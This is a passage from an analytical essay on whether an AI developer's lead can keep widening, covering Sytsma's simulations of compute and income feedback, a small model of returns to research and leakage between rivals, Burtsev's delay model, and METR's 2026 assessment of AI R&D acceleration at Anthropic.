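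If a is −0.14, copying and other catch-up would halve the capability gap in about five years if nothing else were happening. If a is 0.1, the gap would grow by about 10 per cent a year on its own, because better AI would help the leader's research more than copying would help the follower. This is the self-accelerating case, and in Sytsma's model the lead widens whenever a is positive.

A lead can also widen when a is negative. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI attracts more use. While hardware is plentiful, this loop widens the lead if b × c is larger than the product of the follower's two catch-up rates, in capability and in deployment. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, b and c are both 0.9 and both catch-up rates are 0.2, so the lead widens because 0.81 is larger than 0.04. If b and c were only 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and the gaps would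 close.

Once hardware runs short, the self-improvement loop depends on income. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to expand as fast. The follower also gains less from copying, because it lacks the machines to make full use of what it copies. This loop gives a reason for an advantage in compute to keep growing, which Heim's argument lacks.

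### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing them at random from ranges he considered plausible. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. If two economies started out equal, one would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that ratio.

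The share of runs that reached this threshold ranged from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a 24-month head start and fast investment. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start was. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average.

Self-accelerating AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, or 96 per cent. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 of them mainly through reinvestment in hardware and two through learning from deployment. Learning from deployment rarely got far by itself because deployment soon outgrew the available hardware. In Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* essay, the median time to the threshold is about 10 years with self-accelerating AI and about 14.5 years without it, though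 some runs with it took only three.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. He drew a from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62 per cent of runs had self-accelerating AI from the start. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78 per cent reached the threshold, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-accelerating AI a 10 per cent chance would expect about 13 per cent of runs to reach the threshold, instead of 51 per cent.

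The top of that range, 0.50, also rests on a guess about copying. Sytsma supposed that only the leader had automated AI research and that this made its software progress four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for capability, which has some support in earlier estimates, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying, a figure he chose for simplicity. If only a tenth survived, the top of the range would be about 0.2, and about 41 per cent of runs would have self-accelerating AI. Sceptics who expect followers to automate research too would put the top of the range lower still.

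The simulation can show that a lead could keep growing without self-improving AI, given assumptions that are at least consistent with one another. But in the simulation, money and machines alone rarely produced an enormous lead within 20 years.

### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower. In "full-stack denial", it restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The follower responds once the leader's income reaches five times its own. The table gives the percentage of runs that would otherwise have reached the hundredfold gap but stayed below it for the full 20 years.

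| Response | With self-accelerating AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-accelerating AI and 6.9 years without it. With self-accelerating AI, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, roughly twice as often as when it acted at a fivefold gap.

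Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but his results only partly support this. At a fivefold gap, in runs without self-accelerating AI, stronger denial tripled the success rate, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier or later made little difference. These figures come from only about 80 cases.

The responses he chose do poorly against self-accelerating AI largely because they are small. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06, which does little when a can be as high as 0.50. A response that did more damage to the leader's research would look better, but it's not obvious how a follower could carry one out. Denial works only if the follower or its allies control something the leader needs. In the real competition over chips, the United States is the leader and is also imposing the controls.

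### Economic leads have spread too

The strongest objection to this view is that rivals eroded earlier economic leads, such as Britain's, as well as technological ones.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers an argument much like Sytsma's reinvestment loop. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, so its growth would keep speeding up and a larger economy would outgrow a smaller one. Forethought accepts much of this but finds one objection fairly convincing, that technology spreads. In the twentieth century, countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed.

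Trade makes it even harder for one country to outgrow all the others. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the other three quarters traded with one another. Trade could also spread the machines. AI can supply thinking, but it needs factories, raw materials and, at first, human labor. Most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. American AI companies would compete to sell this kind of help.

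Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Sytsma's model leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs, so it cannot show how much that trade would weaken the reinvestment loop.

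Some historical evidence suggests that a lead can last. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies how technologies spread between countries over two centuries. Poor countries began adopting new technologies sooner after rich ones did, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. This difference in use accounts for the widening income gap in the twentieth century. A working-paper version attributes 80 per cent of the income divergence since 1820 to the two patterns together.

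This is probably the best historical support for Heim's claim that models can converge while their use does not. But it compares rich countries with poor ones, and Japan's rapid growth is a better guide to the case of a large industrial rival close behind the leader.

The country behind in models might even be better at using them. In his Oxford thesis, Ding (2021) argues that countries could overtake the industrial leader by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, without having to dominate the newest industries. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the United States Congress on China, points to the data that Chinese manufacturers collect by using AI. Open models reduce the compute needed to deploy AI, so collecting this data depends less and less on the most advanced chips. If that is right, learning from deployment could help China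 catch up, and American chip controls would do little to stop it. Sytsma makes a similar point in his essay, calling such controls possibly "necessary but not sufficient".

Sytsma also limits his claims to income, leaving out military power, alliances and third countries, and he assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. His model keeps the catch-up rates fixed, although a follower has more to gain from copying when it is far behind. He acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

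## When a lead grows: the arithmetic of feedback and leakage

Sytsma's model combines the leader's self-improvement and the follower's copying in one number, a. The smaller model below separates them to show how each affects a lead. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Both developers have the same chips, and at first neither copies the other.

### The returns parameter

Let A be the level of a developer's software, starting at 1 when AI takes over the research. When A reaches 2, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a law of innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

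- Monthly change in A = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives:

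- Monthly change in A = k × A^(1−β+λ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates with no added chips. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero as the software improves.

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The threshold is r = 1, just as the threshold in Yudkowsky's chain reaction is one further split atom for each atom that splits.

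Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling efficiency takes two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing, and r is about 0.6. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, r is about 1.7, and all the doublings, however many there are, happen within the first eight months.

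No real technology improves without limit in eight months, so r must eventually fall. This doesn't establish where it would start to fall or whether it is above 1 now.

Software can also improve a lot when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth would take less than 5 days.

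### Two developers on one curve

The table below adds a follower that does exactly what the leader did, six months later, and shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's. With λ at 1 and k at 0.173 a month, both developers start at a pace that would double their software every four months. Month 0 is when AI takes over the leader's research.

| Month | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
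| 6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.8 | no value |

With r = 1, both developers double every four months, so a six-month lead always keeps the leader one and a half doublings ahead, or a factor of 2.8. With r = 2, the leader's level is 1/(1 − 0.087t)² after t months. At month 10 the leader is at about 56 and the follower at 2.3. The formula reaches infinity after about eleven and a half months, so the column has no value for month 60. With r = 0.5, software improves by the same amount every month, so the six-month lead matters less and less. By month 60 the leader is at 11.4 and the follower at 10.4.

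The follower is exactly six months behind in all three columns. What r determines is whether those six months turn into a wider gap.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a dominance doctrine, which claims that any gap could only grow. In this model, that is true of the ratio only if r is above 1. At r = 1 the ratio stays constant, although the difference in level grows, and below 1 the ratio shrinks. Automating all AI research is therefore not enough for the doctrine's claim to hold, even when nobody copies anything.

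When r is below 1, a follower can close the ratio without copying, so narrowing gaps are poor evidence of leakage. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines what predicts a developer's score in each area of ability when it replaces one model with another. Developers improved more in areas where they lagged. But once the study controlled for the old model's strength, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study suggests that shared tests give developers similar incentives and that diminishing returns may let weaker models catch up. However, leaderboards cover only released models, and this comparison could miss copying that helps a developer in every area at once.

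### Adding leakage

The leakage rate, δ (delta), is the share of the remaining gap that a follower closes each month by copying, hiring, reading or theft. It is easiest to work with when the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so that parity is 0 and a twofold lead is about 0.69. Let gL be the leader's monthly growth rate and gF the rate the follower would manage without any leakage. Then:

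- Monthly change in the log gap = gL − gF − δ × log gap

The leader's faster research widens the log gap by the same amount every month, while leakage narrows it in proportion to its size. The two effects balance when the log gap is (gL − gF)/δ, where gL and gF are the leader's and follower's own growth rates and δ is the leakage rate. The follower's time lag is the log gap divided by gL, so it settles at (1 − gF/gL)/δ.

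The follower's lag can never exceed 1/δ months, however fast the leader goes. If δ is 0.1, the limit is ten months. A follower ten months behind is missing ten months of the leader's progress. Copying a tenth of that each month gives it a month's progress every month, so it could keep pace without doing any research of its own.

The capability gap has no such limit. In the first row of the next table, the leader's software doubles every four months (gL = 0.173), and the follower's would double every eight months on its own (gF = 0.087). In the second row, automated research makes the leader four times as fast but does nothing for the follower's own research. In the third, it makes both four times as fast. Leakage is 0.1 a month in all three rows. The last column shows how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

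| Case | Time lag in months | Leader's level ÷ follower's | Months to draw level with a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speeds | 5 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Leader four times as fast | 8.75 | 430 | 21 |
| Both four times as fast | 5 | 32 | 7 |

In the second case, the follower has fallen less than four months further behind, but it would need about 430 chips to do the work the leader does with one. That ratio is much larger than Heim's tenfold American advantage in chips. In the third case, the time lag is the same as before anybody sped up, but the ratio has risen from 2.4 to 32.

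The gap takes a while to reach these values, and at first someone who tracked only the time lag could wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up. In the second case, the follower is five months behind when the leader speeds up. About three and a half months later, it reaches the level the leader had at the speedup. The lag has shrunk to about three and a half months, but the leader's software is now 11 times as good as the follower's, up from 2.4 times. After a year the ratio is about 90 and the lag is six and a half months.

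The ten-month limit holds even if the leader keeps accelerating, as it would with r above 1. Each month, a follower exactly ten months behind would gain a tenth of the progress the leader made in the last ten months. Because the leader has been speeding up, that is at least as much as the leader gained in the month the follower is now repeating, so the follower would fall no further behind. The ratio, however, would never settle.

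Gan applies the same mechanism to the 0-to-1 capability scale and derives the formula behind the table's last column. A leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its time lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, and must close the rest through its own research. A leader that only slows down stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If it advances more slowly than that for long enough, the follower overtakes it.

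Gan's leakage rate of 10.6 per cent a month is close to the rate in the table but is not independent support for it. Gan chose it to match two judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. On those assumptions, leakage supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first. In a simpler version without acceleration, the share would be 94 per cent if the lag were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. Nobody has observed the 12-month catch-up time, because no leader has stopped.

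The figure of 430 depends heavily on treating leakage as a share of the logarithmic gap between the two developers. If the follower instead closed a tenth of the plain difference between their levels each month, the leader would end up seven times as good in the second case, up from 1.9 times at the starting speeds, and the time lag would fall from 3.6 months to 2.8. This version is generous to the follower, since a developer at level 1 facing a leader at level 430 would gain about 43 levels from one month of copying, compared with nearly doubling its level in the logarithmic version. Something in between seems most likely, especially if, as Bostrom suggested, a follower that is too far behind can no longer absorb the leader's advances.

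### What the small model leaves out

The model includes the number of researchers but not their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the standard version, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much research it does per chip on those tasks. A follower might be able to make up for less efficient software by buying more chips, but that wouldn't help if the leader's AI could do a kind of research that the follower's could not.

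In the model above, leakage starts as soon as the leader makes an advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that rivals can see a new system only some time after its developer builds it, and shows that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. If followers can copy only systems that are at least three months old, the time lag is three months longer in every row of the table. At the starting speeds, this raises the ratio from 2.4 to 4. When only the leader is four times as fast, its software doubles every month, so the three extra months multiply the ratio by eight, to about 3,400.

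The returns parameter may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could cause "growth spurts". If two steps each use half of a developer's chips and AI improves one until it needs almost no chips, the developer's software gets at most twice as good. Progress then stalls until AI can speed up the other step too. Such a spurt would put the first developer to go through it ahead by less than a factor of two, and that advantage would vanish once the follower went through it too.

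The assumption that software improves by a steady number of doublings each time research doubles is uncertain. Forethought defends it with evidence from other fields, such as the fall in shipbuilding and aerospace costs as total output grows. But it concedes that this evidence is mostly indirect, and lists the assumption among the more likely sources of an error that would overturn its analysis.

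Money and unequal chips, which Sytsma's RAND model includes, are missing too. In the small model a better system is useful only for research.

### Burtsev's model of delay and hardening

The small model's least realistic assumption is probably that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Developers first have to test an idea, train a new model with it and deploy that model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay and makes each further improvement harder as software approaches the limit of current methods.

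Burtsev's counterpart to r is a reproduction number. It equals the amount a better AI system could raise later research productivity, times the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. If the whole gain survived and progress got harder at a constant rate, the number would equal λ/β, so the small model is a special case with no delay.

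The delay greatly slows the growth of the lead. If each improvement in the r = 2 column of the first table takes six months to reach the AI researchers, who work with the starting system until then, the leader's software is 2.2 times as good as the follower's at month 10, instead of 24 times. At month 18 it is 3.2 times as good, and nothing becomes infinite. Burtsev shows that more research effort cannot overcome the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a small gap on the logarithmic scale can at most double every six months. For the gap to grow faster, the developer has to shorten the cycle or increase the feedback.

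Burtsev also runs scenarios that differ only in the size of the gain. All have a six-month delay and two milestones, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to the limit of current methods. He sets the speed of progress so that, without feedback, AI would reach the first milestone in 2050, in line with recent expert surveys.

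| Gain | Years to first milestone | Years from first to second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the second stretch by 19 years. With a gain of 3, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back below 1 well before the first milestone. Even this brief period above 1 leaves AI much further along than it would otherwise have been.

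The last row is the dangerous one for a follower six months behind. The leader covers the stretch between the milestones in 0.45 years, about five months, so it reaches the second before the follower reaches the first. With a gain of 6, the stretch takes 32 months, and the follower is past the first milestone for the last 26 of them. Bostrom makes the same comparison between the length of a takeoff and the length of a lag, but here the strength of the feedback determines how long the takeoff lasts. Burtsev stresses that these are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the gain, the surviving fraction or the rate of hardening, and the positions of the milestones are arbitrary.

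The scenarios also show why it is hard to tell from outside whether a leader has crossed the threshold or is only speeding up. More chips or more researchers speed up progress without necessarily changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not show that the number is above 1. Burtsev would look for evidence that each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

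In the small model, improvements leak only from leader to follower. Burtsev lets them pass in every direction, which can change who crosses the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, so improvements would die out in either. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair's number is 1.1, and improvements grow.

He compares a closed network with an open one. In the closed network, a leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, laboratories learn little from one another, and they gradually diverge. In the open network, no laboratory reaches 1 alone, but they learn a lot from one another. The open network gets from the first milestone to the second in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 in the closed one, although it puts 20 per cent less effort into research and has a longer delay.

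This gives some support to Christiano's objection to hoarding, since a leader that shuts itself off also loses what it would have gained from its rivals. It may accept that loss, because its lead grows only in the closed network. Burtsev chose the strength of exchange in both networks, so the comparison can't show which one real AI developers resemble.

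## Is AI research speeding itself up?

In the small model, a leader's advantage grows by itself only if the returns parameter r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Analysts have estimated r from the history of AI software. More direct evidence came in 2026, when Anthropic let outsiders examine how fast it was improving its own models and why.

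### Estimates of r from past progress

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and research effort every 12, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, so r is 2. If both double every six months, r is 1.

Forethought made this comparison in 2025, using estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved in several kinds of AI. Most of the estimates measure how much less compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The last column of the table only illustrates what r would be if research effort had doubled every 12 months, which is not Forethought's figure.

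| Software | Months for efficiency to double | Illustrative r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 | 0.75 |
| Image recognition, running | 15 | 0.8 |
| Language models, training | 8 | 1.5 |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| The game of Go, training | 4 | 3 |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Forethought gave most weight to language models, since AI researchers would probably be language models too. It thought eight months was too slow, because that figure leaves out gains made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning. It thought 3.6 months was too fast, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also cut the cost of running a model. It settled on about six months. It compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would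 put r above 1.

The six-month figure is a compromise between two imperfect measurements. The estimate for training alone has a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months.

Measuring research effort by the number of researchers is a bigger problem, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose that in a year software efficiency doubles twice, the number of researchers doubles once, and the number of chips they use doubles three times. Counting only the researchers gives an r of 2. But if researchers and chips matter equally, it took four doublings of input to double software efficiency twice. Doubling the researchers alone would then produce only half a doubling of software efficiency, so r is 0.5.

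Forethought points out that better software has also let the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of experiments, research input in this example doubled six times in the year, and each of those doublings produced only a third of a doubling in software efficiency. But doubling software efficiency would then double both the experiments and the AI researchers, so r would be about 0.67, above 0.5 but still below 1. The same history can therefore put r above or below the threshold, depending on what counts as research.

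Forethought's measure also misses some progress, and counting it would raise r. The measure tracks efficiency, which means doing the same thing with less compute, but many of the most useful advances let AI do something new. For example, training language models on human feedback turned systems that only imitated internet text into useful assistants. Forethought thinks such gains may have mattered more than efficiency, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

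All these figures come from research that people did. They are an uncertain guide to a time when AI does it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed look at whether AI is speeding up a developer's research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

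The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past efficiency gains, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and its own surveys and forecasts. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

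METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on adding compute, so a developer would normally need to increase something else a great deal to go much faster. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

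The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

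If its scores were too low just before October 2025, that would make the earlier trend look flatter and the later one steeper.

METR lists other reasons why it could be overstating the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on those tasks. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, so a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's usefulness in practice, and some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months.

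Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That is possible, but METR says that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

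### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI is causing it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that Anthropic now works at twice its old speed, and that without AI it would work at about 1.2 times its old speed. AI would then be making its research about 1.7 times as fast.

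This helps explain an apparent disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR was comparing Anthropic's progress in October with its progress in earlier years. So METR could be right that progress had doubled even if AI sped up the research by less than a factor of two.

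However, Anthropic's private estimate was closer to a doubling than its public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the factor just below 2 in the private version of its risk report and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

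Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic itself became less confident in August because models were doing so well on its best tests that further improvement no longer showed. In September, according to thezvi, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. This was not a finding that research had doubled in speed for any sustained period.

### What employees and their code can show

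Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, those using its most capable internal model thought on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was about double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not necessarily speed up the whole company.

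*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thinks gains of that size are very unlikely.

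METR had raised similar problems in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

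Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times as much code implies that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. A common economic formula shows how this might work. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work contribute equally to the result, eight times as much code with the same amount of everything else would multiply output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding contributed only a third, output would double. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

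One reader replied that his team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If that is typical, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail, and counting it overstates the gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. The eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work has sped up too or that each piece of code now gets less of it.

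### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the result.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go about a third faster, but if AI took as long as people would have, there would be no speed-up. The 26 per cent also leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead. Employees told METR that most of the speed-up still came from this help, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

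Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar account in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of its speed.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the trend in Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that later tasks will be about as easy to hand over to AI as earlier ones. But developers probably hand over the easiest tasks first, and deciding which research is worth doing may be one of the last.

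### One-off and compounding acceleration

If a developer's models used to gain 10 index points a year and gained 20 in the latest year, the developer might have made a single jump, moved permanently to a higher speed, or started to accelerate continuously. The table shows what each possibility would mean for the following two years.

| Kind of acceleration | Points gained, latest year | Next year | Year after |
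|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump, then the old speed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting doubling | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compounding, speed doubles each year | 20 | 40 | 80 |

An average for the latest year, such as METR's 1.9, is the same in all three cases.

A single jump could come from spending more on one model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation for the unusually large gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information suggests that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, progress might slow again once compute returns to its usual trend.

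A faster rate can also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the length of task AI can complete had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes much of the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Models improve unusually fast while developers shift compute into this more productive kind of training, but its share of compute cannot keep growing forever. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

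METR's finding on training compute makes extra spending a less likely explanation for Anthropic's latest year. thezvi argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but that three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, rule this out. Including them also helped raise the estimate to METR's 1.9 from 1.7, the figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic had given with its Haiku 5.5 model. The case against a single jump and part of the increase in the estimate therefore depend on three models that nobody outside can test.

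METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that was likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate even faster. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view.

Even if progress at Anthropic kept accelerating for another year or two, r might still be below 1. Developers are handing over more of their research to AI each year, and that alone makes research faster. This source of acceleration will end once AI does all of the research, and progress on the same chips will then keep accelerating only if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's later finding of a doubling is compatible with that judgement, because AI can double the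 speed of research without the feedback becoming self-sustaining.

Technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He thought OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on a set of real research tasks. He also tried to convert Anthropic's index score for Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's public scale, in case the company's own tests overstated its models' abilities. Flat results on whole research tasks are good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, since AI that cannot finish a project can still help people finish it sooner.

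Public records of discoveries provide evidence that companies cannot redact. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Algorithms are the closest of these fields to AI research, while more mathematical proofs would not necessarily lead to better AI. A developer could also speed up its own research for months without any change in the public record.

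### Anthropic's speed and its lead

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its findings cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. Suppose developer A used to gain 10 index points a year and developer B gained 15, and both now gain 19. A now grows 1.9 times as fast as before and B about 1.3 times, but the gap between them has stopped changing. Something like this may have happened, since METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

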